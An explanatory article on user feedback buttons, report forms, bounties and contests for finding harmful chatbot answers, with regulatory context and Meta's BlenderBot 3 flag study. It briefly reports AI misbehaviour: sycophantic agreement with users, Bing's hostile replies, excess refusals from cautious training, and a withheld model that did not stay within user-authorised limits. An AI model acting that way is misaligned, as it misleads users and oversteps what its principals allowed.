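# User Feedback and Paid Contests as Ways to Find Harmful Chatbot Outputs

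## How chatbot makers ask users to report harmful outputs

Companies that run chatbots ask users to report answers that are wrong, offensive or dangerous. They collect in-interface feedback, meaning the ratings, categories and comments that users send from inside the chat product, and sometimes they pay for useful reports. OpenAI did both when it released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) asked users for feedback on problematic answers and mistakes by the content filter. It also invited them to enter a contest with prizes of up to $500 in credit for its paid developer service. The company was most interested in harmful outputs that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", and in reports that would help it understand new risks and possible ways to reduce them.

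### What OpenAI was asking for

A harmful output is a chatbot answer that injures, misleads or endangers the user or someone else, or helps a person to do so. An example is an answer that gives a parent the wrong dose of fever medicine for a toddler. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) sorted such answers into three kinds in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. A chatbot may generate the offensive content itself, as Microsoft's Tay did before the company shut it down in March 2016. It may go along with something harmful the user typed. When researchers told Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied "Heck women:(". Or a chatbot may give unsafe advice when someone's safety is at stake.

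As an example of this last kind, Dinan and colleagues reprint a conversation from a 2018 study by Bickmore and colleagues. A participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten, a misunderstanding that Bickmore and colleagues judged could have led to death.

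Non-adversarial use means that the person is not trying to make the chatbot misbehave, as when someone asks about drinking alcohol while taking a prescription drug. A person who hides a request for bomb-making instructions in a fake film script is using the chatbot adversarially. OpenAI's launch post did not explain why the company preferred reports from non-adversarial use. It may have been because harm in ordinary use falls on people who did nothing to provoke it, and testers who focus on attacking a model are not well placed to find that harm.

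The request about the content filter concerned a classifier, separate from the chatbot, that warns about or blocks prompts and answers. It might, for example, cover an explicit sexual story with a warning. ChatGPT's filter used OpenAI's Moderation API, and OpenAI told users to expect both false positives and false negatives. A false positive is acceptable content that the filter warns about or blocks, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of paracetamol. A false negative is violating content that the filter lets through, such as a death threat in slang that the classifier does not recognise.

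### Why a developer asks the public

OpenAI had already learned that it was poor at predicting what people would do with a language model. In June 2020 it began letting outside developers build on GPT-3, an ancestor of the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for dangers predicted by its own and others' research, such as misleading political content and malware, but it then encountered spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading texts, but a pilot study later showed that the cap had little effect on violations of its policies. The academic benchmarks it had used to measure safety often had little in common with the problems it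 met in practice.

More testing before release would help, up to a point. Dinan and colleagues, who published a set of safety checks for chatbots, cautioned that such checks can reveal particular errors but cannot prove that there are none. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI drew a conclusion that suits a developer: there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it must learn the rest from real use.

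OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The developer releases a system with safeguards to a limited group, watches what happens, corrects what it can, widens the group, and applies the lessons to the next, more capable system. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the reasoning. In 2019 the company at first withheld GPT-2, a much weaker model, because it feared malicious use. It later came to see AI progress as a series of steps, each somewhat more useful than the last, and on that view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This reasoning depends heavily on the steps being small. If the next system differs sharply from the current one, reports about the current one are a poor guide to it, and OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive". It also acknowledges that ChatGPT's release divided the field, and that people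 who expected a sudden jump in capability tended to see it as a setback.

Companies also have commercial reasons to collect user feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, list four benefits to the company: the feedback is inexpensive, comes in volume, may represent real use better than the judgements of paid annotators, and can raise users' trust in the product. The journalist Christopher Mims (2023), in *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies’ Guinea Pigs*, argued that the first company to market gains a large lead from the data its users generate. Nathan Lambert, then a scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told him that firms without such data must pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions, for an inferior substitute. A developer would therefore want the feedback even if it did nothing for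 safety, which doesn't refute the safety argument but is a reason to ask what the company does with the reports.

### The objection that users are test subjects

When a developer learns about a harm from its users, at least one user has already encountered it. Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the practice to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to see whether it causes cancer: "After, you can't take it back". Drawing on her research on learning, she told Mims that people new to a subject form lasting opinions within a narrow window, so false information from a chatbot that sounds confident can do damage that a later correction does not undo. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said that society has standards for releasing drugs and vehicles but had none for chatbots.

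The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compared chatbots to drugs in The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*. A drug company must show that a product is safe and effective before general sale, by testing it on volunteers who have given informed consent. It cannot sell a drug with known faults and promise to learn from the patients. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, Frances, a psychiatrist, and Pennington, a computer scientist, made a similar complaint in Psychiatric Times' *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025). They wrote that OpenAI had released the chatbot before doing the necessary testing, and that the public had become "unwitting guinea pigs".

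The developers replied that they had no other way to get the information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that people had to see the tools early, "while still somewhat broken", for developers to get enough input and enough attempts to fix them. Managers at Microsoft and Google gave Mims similar reasons for releasing their chatbots. OpenAI also says that it tests its models before release, including more than six months of safety work on GPT-4, and that it widens access gradually.

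Gradual access is the weak part of this reply, because ChatGPT opened to the public at once, whereas GPT-3 had started as a private beta. ChatGPT's makers also underestimated how many people would come. In an account of the launch that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, employees bet on the number of users in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people arrived within five days. The drug comparison is also imperfect, since Mizrahi notes that trials continue after a drug reaches the market. Both sides therefore accept monitoring after release but disagree about how much a company must establish beforehand. The developers' case looks strongest for errors that are mild, visible and easy to correct, such as an arithmetic mistake, and weakest for Kidd's kind of harm, where a fix protects later users but comes too late for the first.

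In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections for minors. According to Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), testers from the watchdog Common Sense Media posed as teenagers and spent up to an hour at a time discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The accounts registered as their parents' received only a handful of alerts. OpenAI disputed the finding, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Either way, a teenager having such a conversation is unlikely to fill in a feedback form. OpenAI does find some faults itself before the public can. A few weeks earlier, it had held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised, according to CBS News'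 *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### From a bad answer to a fix

In their reply, the developers also assume that reports lead to fixes. The chatbot in the painkiller conversation could, for instance, have a feedback button under each answer.

Users have to notice a problem before they can report it, and this participant probably would not have filed a report, having left satisfied. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety Nudges* that users have difficulty detecting invented facts, overconfidence and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest) in everyday use. They gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged such behaviour for two weeks, and nearly all of them said it made them more aware of possible harms. These self-reports don't measure how much the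 users had been missing.

A user who notices a problem still has to report that a particular output or filter decision was wrong or harmful. Frik and colleagues examined 32 AI products and features that ask for feedback. Common faults included hard-to-find entry points, unclear wording and little thought for what users get out of giving feedback.

An invented example shows how the evidence depends on users both noticing harmful answers and reporting them. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers in a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Users notice 400 of the harmful answers and report 20. They also report 60 harmless answers that annoyed them.

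- Prevalence is the share of all outputs, conversations or users in which a given harm occurs. Here 1,000 of a million answers are harmful, which is 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of reported outputs that turn out to be harmful. The company received 80 reports and 20 were about harmful answers, which is 25%.
- Recall is the share of all harmful outputs that users report. They reported 20 out of 1,000, which is 2%.

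The company can calculate precision by reading its 80 reports, but not prevalence or recall, which depend on the 980 harmful answers that nobody reported.

Once a report arrives, staff or software must sort it by validity, severity and owner (triage) before anyone investigates. The painkiller report could go to the team that handles medical advice or to whoever maintains the alarm function, or it could be classed as a misunderstanding. It may stall if no policy covers the case. OpenAI admitted in *Lessons learned* that it had been slower to act on some misuse by its customers where it had no clear policy, and the same gap would delay a user's report. A single report is also easy to dismiss as a fluke. In the position paper *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for collecting individual reports about one system over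 time and acting on the pattern.

Some reports get no proper answer. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) draws on interviews with users of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. A few participants recalled that when they tried to report harmful experiences, the companies responded with deflection, blame or silence. One had tried official channels after trouble on several platforms. A few accounts are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but a user with that experience has little reason to report again.

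Investigating chatbot outputs poses a special problem because the chatbot may not repeat the reported answer. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT could respond differently to a slight rephrasing, or to a second attempt at the same prompt. An investigator who types in the user's question may therefore get a harmless answer and dismiss the report. A report that contains only the last answer may also leave out the context that makes it harmful. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!", which seems harmless unless the reader knows that it follows a hateful statement.

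If the investigator confirms the problem, the company can retrain the model, adjust the filter or restrict the product. Restricting the product is often the quickest. In February 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced hostile and disturbing answers in long conversations, Microsoft limited conversations to six questions. Retraining can improve the model more broadly. OpenAI stated in *Our approach to AI safety* that answers ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving the accuracy of GPT-4, which it called 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. The figure is the company's own and does not separate the effect of the flags from that of other changes between the two models. Retraining can also create new problems. OpenAI noted that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it could have answered correctly.

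The losses multiply from step to step. If triage misfiles half of the 20 good reports in the invented example, and investigators can't reproduce half of the rest, five of the 1,000 harmful answers reach a possible fix. Those five are unlikely to be a fair sample of the thousand, because users tend to miss bad medical advice in a friendly tone but easily notice an obscene insult.

### Contests and bounties

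Money can help with the early steps by giving people a reason to look for harmful answers and write them up properly. Companies usually offer it through a feedback contest or a bounty. In a feedback contest, judges give a fixed number of prizes to the best reports received by a deadline. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered up to twenty prizes for entries received by 31 December 2022. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each report that meets stated conditions. Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and OpenAI wrote in the launch post that it was partly inspired by work by Kenway and colleagues on extending bug bounties to the harms that algorithms cause.

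A bounty pays as much for the twenty-first good report as for the first, provided it meets the conditions, while OpenAI's contest would have paid nothing for it. A contest organiser knows the maximum cost in advance and can let the judges decide which reports are valuable, which suits a company that does not yet know what it is looking for. A bounty sponsor has to say beforehand what it will pay for. That is manageable for a flaw that an engineer can demonstrate on request, but much harder for an answer that misled one person once in the middle of a long conversation.

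## Designing the feedback button and the report form

Contests and bounties reach people who are willing to look for harmful answers. Other users mostly report from the chat window, with a button and a short form, and the design of both affects which harms the company hears about. Users who can't find the button don't send a report. If the only option is a thumbs-down, the company can't tell from the rating whether the user is complaining about a dull poem or advice to take a dangerous dose of a drug.

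Research on how people use such forms is scarce. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Most had already given feedback through the interface. The researchers recruited them through their own social media accounts, online forums and Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. More than three quarters were under 35, and 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. The sample does not represent ChatGPT users in general or those who send feedback, as the researchers acknowledge, so the percentages describe only the respondents.

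Frik and colleagues began with 40 products that use generative AI and compared the 32 that let users give feedback on it. These were ten chatbots and similar tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 22 AI features inside shops, search engines and other apps. Next, 24 employees of the online marketplace eBay, including designers, engineers and legal staff, each rated three products against 11 heuristics, or rules of thumb for usable design, such as making the starting point obvious. Finally, 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried a prototype form. The researchers gave each of them an imagined problem, such as a biased or offensive answer, and watched how they tried to report it to eBay.

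The ratings are little help in choosing a design, because the paper gives no scores for individual products and reports only that chatbots and shopping features did about equally well. The experts' comments and the 13 test sessions are more useful. The sessions can show that a misunderstanding happens, but 13 people are too few to show how often. The participants were also imagining problems on a shopping site, where less is at stake than in a conversation about medicine. eBay helped fund the work and employs two of the four authors, although the outside researchers ran the user tests themselves to avoid bias.

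### Where to put the button

A designer can show the button under every answer, reveal it only when the user hovers over the text or presses on it, or put it in a menu. Hiding it keeps the screen clean but probably reduces the number of reports. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 people explained why they had given no feedback. The most common reason, chosen by 27, was that they did not know they could. Another 21 lacked the time or interest. Only one was dissatisfied with ChatGPT and believed that feedback would change nothing.

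All the eBay testers noticed a thumbs-up and thumbs-down directly below the answer, though some did not fully understand their purpose. They noticed thumbs below the answer faster than thumbs above it because they read from top to bottom. Some overlooked thumbs placed over a picture. A bold text label made the icons easier to notice, and many testers understood from the words "Give feedback" that they could do more than vote. Some of the experts preferred icons alone, which take up less space. Reporting was often harder on phones than on the web because the route to the form was longer, and a few products had no form in the mobile version.

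A button under each answer ties the report to that answer. This works for a single error, such as a wrong dose, but works badly for a harm that builds up over many messages, as when a chatbot agrees a little more each time with a user's delusion. Frik and colleagues found that products rarely asked for feedback on a whole chat. Even for a single answer, people disagreed about what the thumbs buttons rated. When the prototype showed generated text together with recommended products, some testers thought they were rating the recommendations and others the whole feature. A chatbot's report form could clear this up by asking whether the problem is in this answer or in the conversation as a whole.

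### A vote or a flag

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are familiar and take one tap. In the ChatGPT survey, 76% of respondents had used them and 29% had written a comment. The eBay testers mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One complained that a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". A plain text link was easier to miss.

Thumbs buttons work less well for reporting serious harm. Some testers whose scenario involved a serious harm or a technical fault didn't use the thumbs at first, especially if they thought they were only for voting. They looked instead for a reporting option in a menu or for customer support. Some expected to report the problem to the chatbot itself. A user who does this may leave believing the company knows, but the complaint reaches nobody unless the company has built a way to pick up complaints typed into the chat.

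A flag beside the thumbs confused some testers, who could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the thumbs as the main starting point and adding a "Report a problem" option, with a flag icon, to the menu, where some testers who had serious problems to report had looked. The company then has to merge the reports from both places. Both need to accept reports of harm, because a user who has already pressed thumbs-down on a dangerous answer may not start again in the menu.

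ChatGPT uses the thumbs buttons for both ordinary feedback and safety reports. According to OpenAI's help page on reporting content, the user, on a phone or on the web, taps thumbs-down under the message, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. This works for people who guess that a safety report begins with a thumbs-down, but anyone who stops after the first tap has told OpenAI only that something was wrong. Conversations shared by link, customised versions of ChatGPT (GPTs) and advertisements have an explicit "Report" command, but for ChatGPT's own answers the page lists only the thumbs-down and a general web form.

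Reporting starts in a similar way on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *Report a Concern* (2026) directs users to the thumbs-down button. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* also lists an email address for safety issues, a web form for content that breaks Anthropic's policies or local law, and a "report" button on shared conversations. Users can report universal jailbreaks (techniques that repeatedly get around safety measures) through a separate form if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats.

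Gemini separates the routes more. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, a user who gets an unsafe answer clicks "Bad response" and can then choose the reason "Offensive / Unsafe". To report an answer for legal reasons, the user opens the menu under it and picks "Report legal issue". General complaints go through the help menu. Google's office apps have a quick vote and, in the menu under Gemini's answer, a "Report" command for things like spam, fraud or illegal content. That is close to the layout Frik and colleagues recommend.

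Google has a separate route for legal reports, so users must judge whether a problem is a legal one, which many cannot do. The eBay testers doubted that they or other users of the form could tell whether an answer violated copyright or privacy rules. OpenAI combines the categories in one option, "Safety or Legal concern", and leaves that decision to triage, which is better if the company has people to sort the reports.

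Only people using the chatbot can press the three companies' rating buttons. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that this excludes everyone else the system may affect. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the applicant can't rate that answer. A public web form lets such people report the problem, provided that it doesn't require an account or a link to the conversation.

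### Choosing the categories

After the user presses the button, the form can offer a list of problems to choose from. Most of the eBay testers liked this because choosing from a list is quicker than writing, and they thought it would help the report reach the right people. A list also shows users what the company wants to hear about. All the lists that Frik and colleagues examined covered the quality of the answer, such as its accuracy, relevance and tone. Only some included harm, bias or offensive content, and a few of those showed these options only after the user had made another choice.

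The researchers suggest six to eight categories, with "Other" at the end, because a longer list can overwhelm people and a shorter one leaves gaps. They advise companies to move popular categories to the top and to reword or drop the ones that hardly anyone uses. But they would keep harm and bias on the list however rarely users choose them, because even a rare report may be important.

The form should let users choose several categories and state clearly that they can. For example, the parent whose chatbot gave the wrong dose of fever medicine received an answer that was both inaccurate and harmful. If the form allows only one choice and the parent picks "Inaccurate", the report will be grouped with reports of wrong film dates. Most of the testers either believed that they could pick only one of the prototype's rounded buttons or were not sure.

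Wording also caused problems. The experts found labels, such as "overactive refusal" and "text rendering", that mean little to anyone but engineers. Testers understood "Unsafe" mainly as physical danger and did not think of harassment. They tended to choose "Stereotyping or bias" and "Harmful or unsafe" together with "Offensive or inappropriate", so the researchers replaced the three categories with "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful". They also merged the legal and privacy categories into "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", using "potential" to make clear that users don't need legal expertise.

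These mergers lose little information on a shopping site. In a general chatbot, "Inappropriate or harmful" would put a swear word in the same category as encouragement to self-harm. The company would need to ask a follow-up question, such as whether anyone is at risk of injury, or have staff read each of these reports before ranking it. If users read "unsafe" as physical danger, a category with that name could be useful in a chatbot that gives medical advice.

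Users may not report harm even when the form has a category for it. In May 2023, ChatGPT's form already had checkboxes based on the idea that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 respondents who had written comments why they had last done so. They gave one point to each motive a respondent ticked and two to the main one. Contributing to AI development scored 159 points, reporting a technical issue 74, and expressing social or ethical concerns 32.

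They attribute this pattern to the design of the feedback features, which they think led users to see their role as improving performance even though OpenAI had asked for reports of harm. The design may be part of the cause, but respondents who had met no harmful answers had no reason to report any, and people who answer surveys on developer forums may care more than most about bugs. The survey can't separate these explanations. A company could test the effect of the design by randomly assigning users different forms and comparing the reports of harm they submit.

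### Leaving room for comments

Categories help a company sort reports, but an investigator usually needs to know what was wrong. A user who marks a paragraph about painkillers as "harmful" could be objecting to the dose, a missing warning about alcohol or the tone. Frik and colleagues recommend including a comment box alongside the categories, whichever ones the user chooses. Some testers read the label "Do you have any other feedback?" as an invitation to mention only problems that were not on the list, so the researchers suggest "Do you have any additional comments? (Optional)" instead. Some also took a box only two or three lines high as a sign that the company wanted a short answer.

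A compulsory comment would get more detail from users who finish the form, but some would give up without even sending their vote. The researchers prefer to keep everything after the thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote optional. One tester disagreed because "sometimes the word optional means you're off the hook". When a user reports serious harm, it may be worth pressing a little harder, perhaps with one direct question about what happened, while still letting them send the report without answering.

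Written comments come from a narrower group of users than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings do. In the ChatGPT survey, respondents who had used AI tools before were more likely to have written a comment, although the association was weak. A company that reads only the comments may learn more about what technically experienced users notice than about what happens to everyone else.

Users also need a way to correct a report. ChatGPT did not let people change their feedback after sending it, which Cooper and Zafiroglu criticise because people may learn something new or change their minds. Frik and colleagues suggest an "Unsend" link that works for five to ten seconds, after which the thumbs under that answer would lock. Locking the thumbs avoids confusion about whether the vote has gone through, but it works poorly for misleading answers. A user may give a thumbs-up to confident medical advice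 on Monday and learn from a pharmacist on Thursday that it was wrong. The company then keeps a vote in favour of the bad answer and has no easy way to receive the correction. Frik and colleagues leave an editing option to future work, but it seems worth building for a chatbot.

### How much of the conversation to attach

The company must decide how much of the conversation to collect with each report. Collecting only the chatbot's answer intrudes least on the user, but it often gives an investigator too little to reproduce or understand the problem. The last question and answer are enough for many factual mistakes. The whole conversation is best for problems that develop gradually, but it is also the most likely to contain private details, such as a diagnosis, a quarrel with a spouse or a colleague's name.

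Asking users for screenshots is a poor substitute. Most of the eBay testers saw some use in them, but many said they probably would not bother, and some assumed the company would have a record of the session anyway. Frik and colleagues advise against asking for screenshots unless the other information proves insufficient.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all collect the conversation when someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people can opt out of having their chats used for training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train its models on the entire conversation around it. This may surprise careful users. The page gives no time limit for keeping feedback.

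Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. It may use the feedback for research and training after removing the link to the user's ID. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes chats that a user deletes from its storage systems within 30 days. It keeps chats that its automated systems flag as violating its policies for up to two years, so someone who reports a harmful answer can leave a longer record than someone whose own prompts broke the rules.

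Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversation for up to three years, without linking them to the user's account. It also collects personal content that Gemini got from connected apps, whereas Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat.

| Chatbot (consumer version) | What goes with a rating | How long the company keeps it | Possible use for training |
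|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Entire conversation | No period given | Yes, even after the user opts out |
| Claude | Entire conversation, without raw content from connected services | Up to 5 years | Yes |
| Gemini | Conversation, included files and content from connected apps | Up to 3 years | Yes, to develop Google's machine learning |

Under these arrangements, one tap both reports a conversation and allows the company to train on it. A person who reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm may well want the company to read the conversation and fix the problem, but not to use it for training. None of the three help pages mentions a way to press the feedback button and agree only to an investigation. With a separate checkbox for training, the company would lose some training data, but it might also receive reports about the most sensitive conversations, which users are likely to hesitate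 to share and a safety team most needs to see.

Feedback is more restricted on business and school accounts. On its Playground, a site where developers try out models, OpenAI shows the thumbs-down only if the customer's organisation has switched on sharing. Clicking it sends OpenAI the conversation up to that point. Google lets people with school accounts, and some with work accounts, rate Gemini's answers but not add comments or attachments. The restriction protects pupils' data, but a pupil who gets a disturbing answer cannot use the rating form to explain what was wrong.

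### What to tell the user

Most of the eBay testers expected a complaint to include the AI's answer and the conversation leading up to it. Only two thought of data they had not typed in, such as their location or purchase history. One was unhappy that a record of the session would be sent, particularly because it was unclear how far back it might go. The company could clear this up with one sentence beside the "Send" button, telling users that it will receive the whole conversation, who may read it and how long it will stay on file.

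Many of the products in the comparison gave no such information. Others gave it only after the user had pressed the thumb button, sometimes after the vote had already been sent. "Learn more" links usually led to a general privacy policy that hardly mentioned feedback. Frik and colleagues recommend a short notice next to the submit button, with a link to a page solely about feedback. Reading the prototype's notice did not change how most testers felt about giving feedback, and some admitted they would probably not read it in real life. The researchers still favour including a notice, because its presence assures people they could find out more.

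The team also tried a switch that let users withhold their ID. Some testers saw the privacy benefit, but most were not very concerned. A few doubted that the switch would do anything, and some wanted eBay to know who they were so it could contact them. It would be unwise to assume that people who consult a chatbot about abuse or addiction would react the same way. The researchers encourage other companies to test the option with their own users.

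Anonymity also has a drawback for users. Once a company has cut the link between a report and an account, it can hardly write back to ask which medicine the user meant or to send a correction. Reports could be anonymous by default, with an optional box for an email address if the user wants a reply.

### Who reads the report and who answers it

The main argument for sending different categories of feedback to different teams, rather than to one general inbox, is that some feedback is much more urgent. If a user reports that a chatbot is coaching a teenager in self-starvation, someone needs to review the report the same day, while a vote on the quality of a poem can wait to be counted.

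Companies disclose little about who reviews user reports. An older version of Anthropic's help page *Reporting Harmful or Illegal Content* said that thumbs-down reports on Claude went to the Trust and Safety team. Google says that "specially trained teams" review feedback on Gemini and that the law sometimes requires human review. OpenAI says a Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT does not rely on unreliable sources. Its page does not name a team for reports made through the "Safety or Legal concern" route.

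Of the 152 survey respondents who had sent ChatGPT written comments, only 17 had received any follow-up from OpenAI, and 15 of those were satisfied with it. Of all 152, 29% agreed that OpenAI had addressed their reasons for writing, 24% disagreed and 47% did neither, perhaps because they had no way of knowing.

A company whose product has millions of users cannot reply personally to every thumbs-down. Frik and colleagues recommend a brief thank-you that reassures people the company will take their feedback seriously, without promising an individual response. Several testers said such a message gave them this impression, and some had initially doubted that anyone would read their report. The researchers also suggest linking to customer support or to a separate way to report serious problems.

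For the most serious categories, which receive fewer reports, a chatbot company could also give each report a reference number, tell the user when to expect an outcome, and meet that date. If the report concerns suicide or violence, the thank-you screen could include a crisis line, because the person reporting may be the one in danger.

Open channels also attract junk reports. Anthropic reserves the right to stop processing notices, after a warning, from people who often send "manifestly unfounded" ones. The word "manifestly" is important because someone who reports five answers in good faith and is wrong about all of them should not lose access to the channel. Otherwise, others will learn not to report when they are unsure.

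### Where a channel is compulsory

Google Play's current policy requires Android apps that generate content with AI to let users report or flag offensive content to the developer without leaving the app, so an email address on a website would not be enough. The policy covers chatbots if conversation is a central feature of the app, as well as AI-generated images and video. Google Play announced the requirement in October 2023, as reported in 9to5Google's *Google Play requiring gen AI apps to let you easily report offensive* (2023).

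Google Play's policy says that apps "must" have a reporting feature, but only that developers "should" use the reports to inform their filtering and moderation. According to Google's explanation of the policy, the offensive content that apps have to prevent includes material that may exploit children and material that can deceive users. An accidental error about a medicine does not clearly count as offensive content. A developer who builds the form only to satisfy Google Play could therefore leave out a category for such errors, even though they matter a great deal.

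China's interim measures on generative AI services have been in force since August 2023. Article 15 requires providers to give people a convenient way to submit complaints and reports, publish how they handle them and how long a response will take, deal with them promptly, and tell people the result. A thumbs-down button that only thanks the user would not meet these requirements.

To comply with Australia's online safety standard for internet services, known as the DIS Standard, Anthropic gives Australian users a complaint form in addition to the thumbs-down button. Users can report harmful material through the form or complain about Anthropic's own compliance with the standard. Anthropic also explains how to take a complaint to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, which gives users recourse if the company does not act.

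The European Union's AI Act does not require every chatbot to have a feedback button. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. User reports could supply some of that data, but the article does not require them, and the EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act has the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that may not be able to see the conversation in question.

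California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, instructs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or from a loss of control over a model. The parent who was told the wrong dose of fever medicine would have nothing to report there and would still depend on the form in the chat window.

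## How much harm users report, and how accurately

To estimate recall, someone has to check the messages that users did not report. Researchers at Meta did this for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that the company opened to the public in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) compared users' flags with the verdicts of independent judges, who also rated messages that users had not flagged.

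BlenderBot 3 was far weaker than today's chatbots, and Meta built it for open-ended chat, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of ChatGPT or Claude in 2026. But outsiders can still use the comparison to estimate how much users leave unreported.

### How Meta checked the flags

BlenderBot 3 ran on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any message from the bot (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason from a menu: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. A banner warned that the bot had problems and that feedback could help improve it.

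Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022, containing 2,762,243 bot messages. Users could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data, and those who did may have been discussing more private matters. A content filter checked each bot message before the user saw it and changed the subject if it predicted a problem. The bot also had fixed replies for signs of self-harm and for medical topics such as covid. Any harmful message in the data had therefore passed these safeguards.

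The researchers paid crowdworkers, people who do small tasks online, to judge the quality of the messages. Three workers rated each message good or bad and gave a reason if it was bad, and the researchers went with the majority.

Xu and colleagues also used the content filter to sort the conversations, labeling a conversation adversarial if the filter flagged more than 5% of its messages and standard otherwise. This gave 60,128 adversarial and 167,509 standard conversations. The standard group only roughly represents non-adversarial use, because the filter responds to wording rather than intent. Someone who politely manipulates the chatbot may count as standard, and a grieving user who swears a lot may count as adversarial. The researchers call the split "relatively arbitrary".

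### How often the judges agreed with users

About 31% of users gave feedback at least once, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. Users rated about 4.5% of the bot's messages, with likes and dislikes almost equally common. They flagged about 0.1% of messages as inappropriate.

| User's verdict on the bot's message | Messages | Share that crowdworkers called bad |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2,637,942 | 17.5% |
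| Liked | 51,338 | 10.3% |
| Inappropriate | 2,272 | 54.2% |
| Off topic | 21,584 | 61.6% |
| Nonsensical | 26,747 | 46.8% |
| Other dislike | 5,195 | 29.5% |

The crowdworkers judged all 2,272 messages flagged as inappropriate and a sample of each other group. They rated 45.8% of the flagged messages good and 54.2% bad. A message could be rated bad for reasons other than harm, such as being dull nonsense, so at most 54% of the flags were accurate reports of harm. Even so, a flagged message was about three times as likely to be bad as a message without feedback, which makes flagged messages a much better starting point than a random sample of the log for someone with limited time to read.

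A verdict of "good" from the crowdworkers doesn't prove that the user was wrong. A joke about drinking may seem fine to three crowdworkers but cruel to a user whose father drank. Xu and colleagues found a lot of disagreement about every type of dislike and attributed it to the general difficulty of judging conversation. The 45.8% measures how often the crowdworkers disagreed with users.

The menu also limits which harms the comparison covers. A confident falsehood about a medicine would belong under "nonsensical or incorrect", so the figures for inappropriate messages mostly measure offensive language and provide almost no information about misleading advice.

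### Estimating how much users left unreported

Crowdworkers called 1.1% of the bot messages they judged inappropriate. If that share held for the whole deployment, an upper limit on recall follows in three steps:

- The bot sent about 30,400 inappropriate messages (1.1% of 2,762,243).
- Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, and crowdworkers agreed that about 1,230 of them were bad (54.2%).
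- Users therefore flagged at most about 4% of the inappropriate messages (1,230 out of 30,400).

This estimate is an upper limit because some of the 1,230 were bad only in other ways, such as being off topic. Xu and colleagues do not give the estimate themselves, and several things could change it.

The number of flags is uncertain. In the researchers' summary statistics, 0.1007% of bot messages were flagged as inappropriate. That implies about 2,780 flags, about 500 more than the crowdworkers judged. The other types of feedback show a similar gap, so the two counts probably cover slightly different sets of messages. With 2,780 flags and the same rate of agreement, the upper limit on recall rises to 5%. Even if all of those flags were correct, recall would be only 9%.

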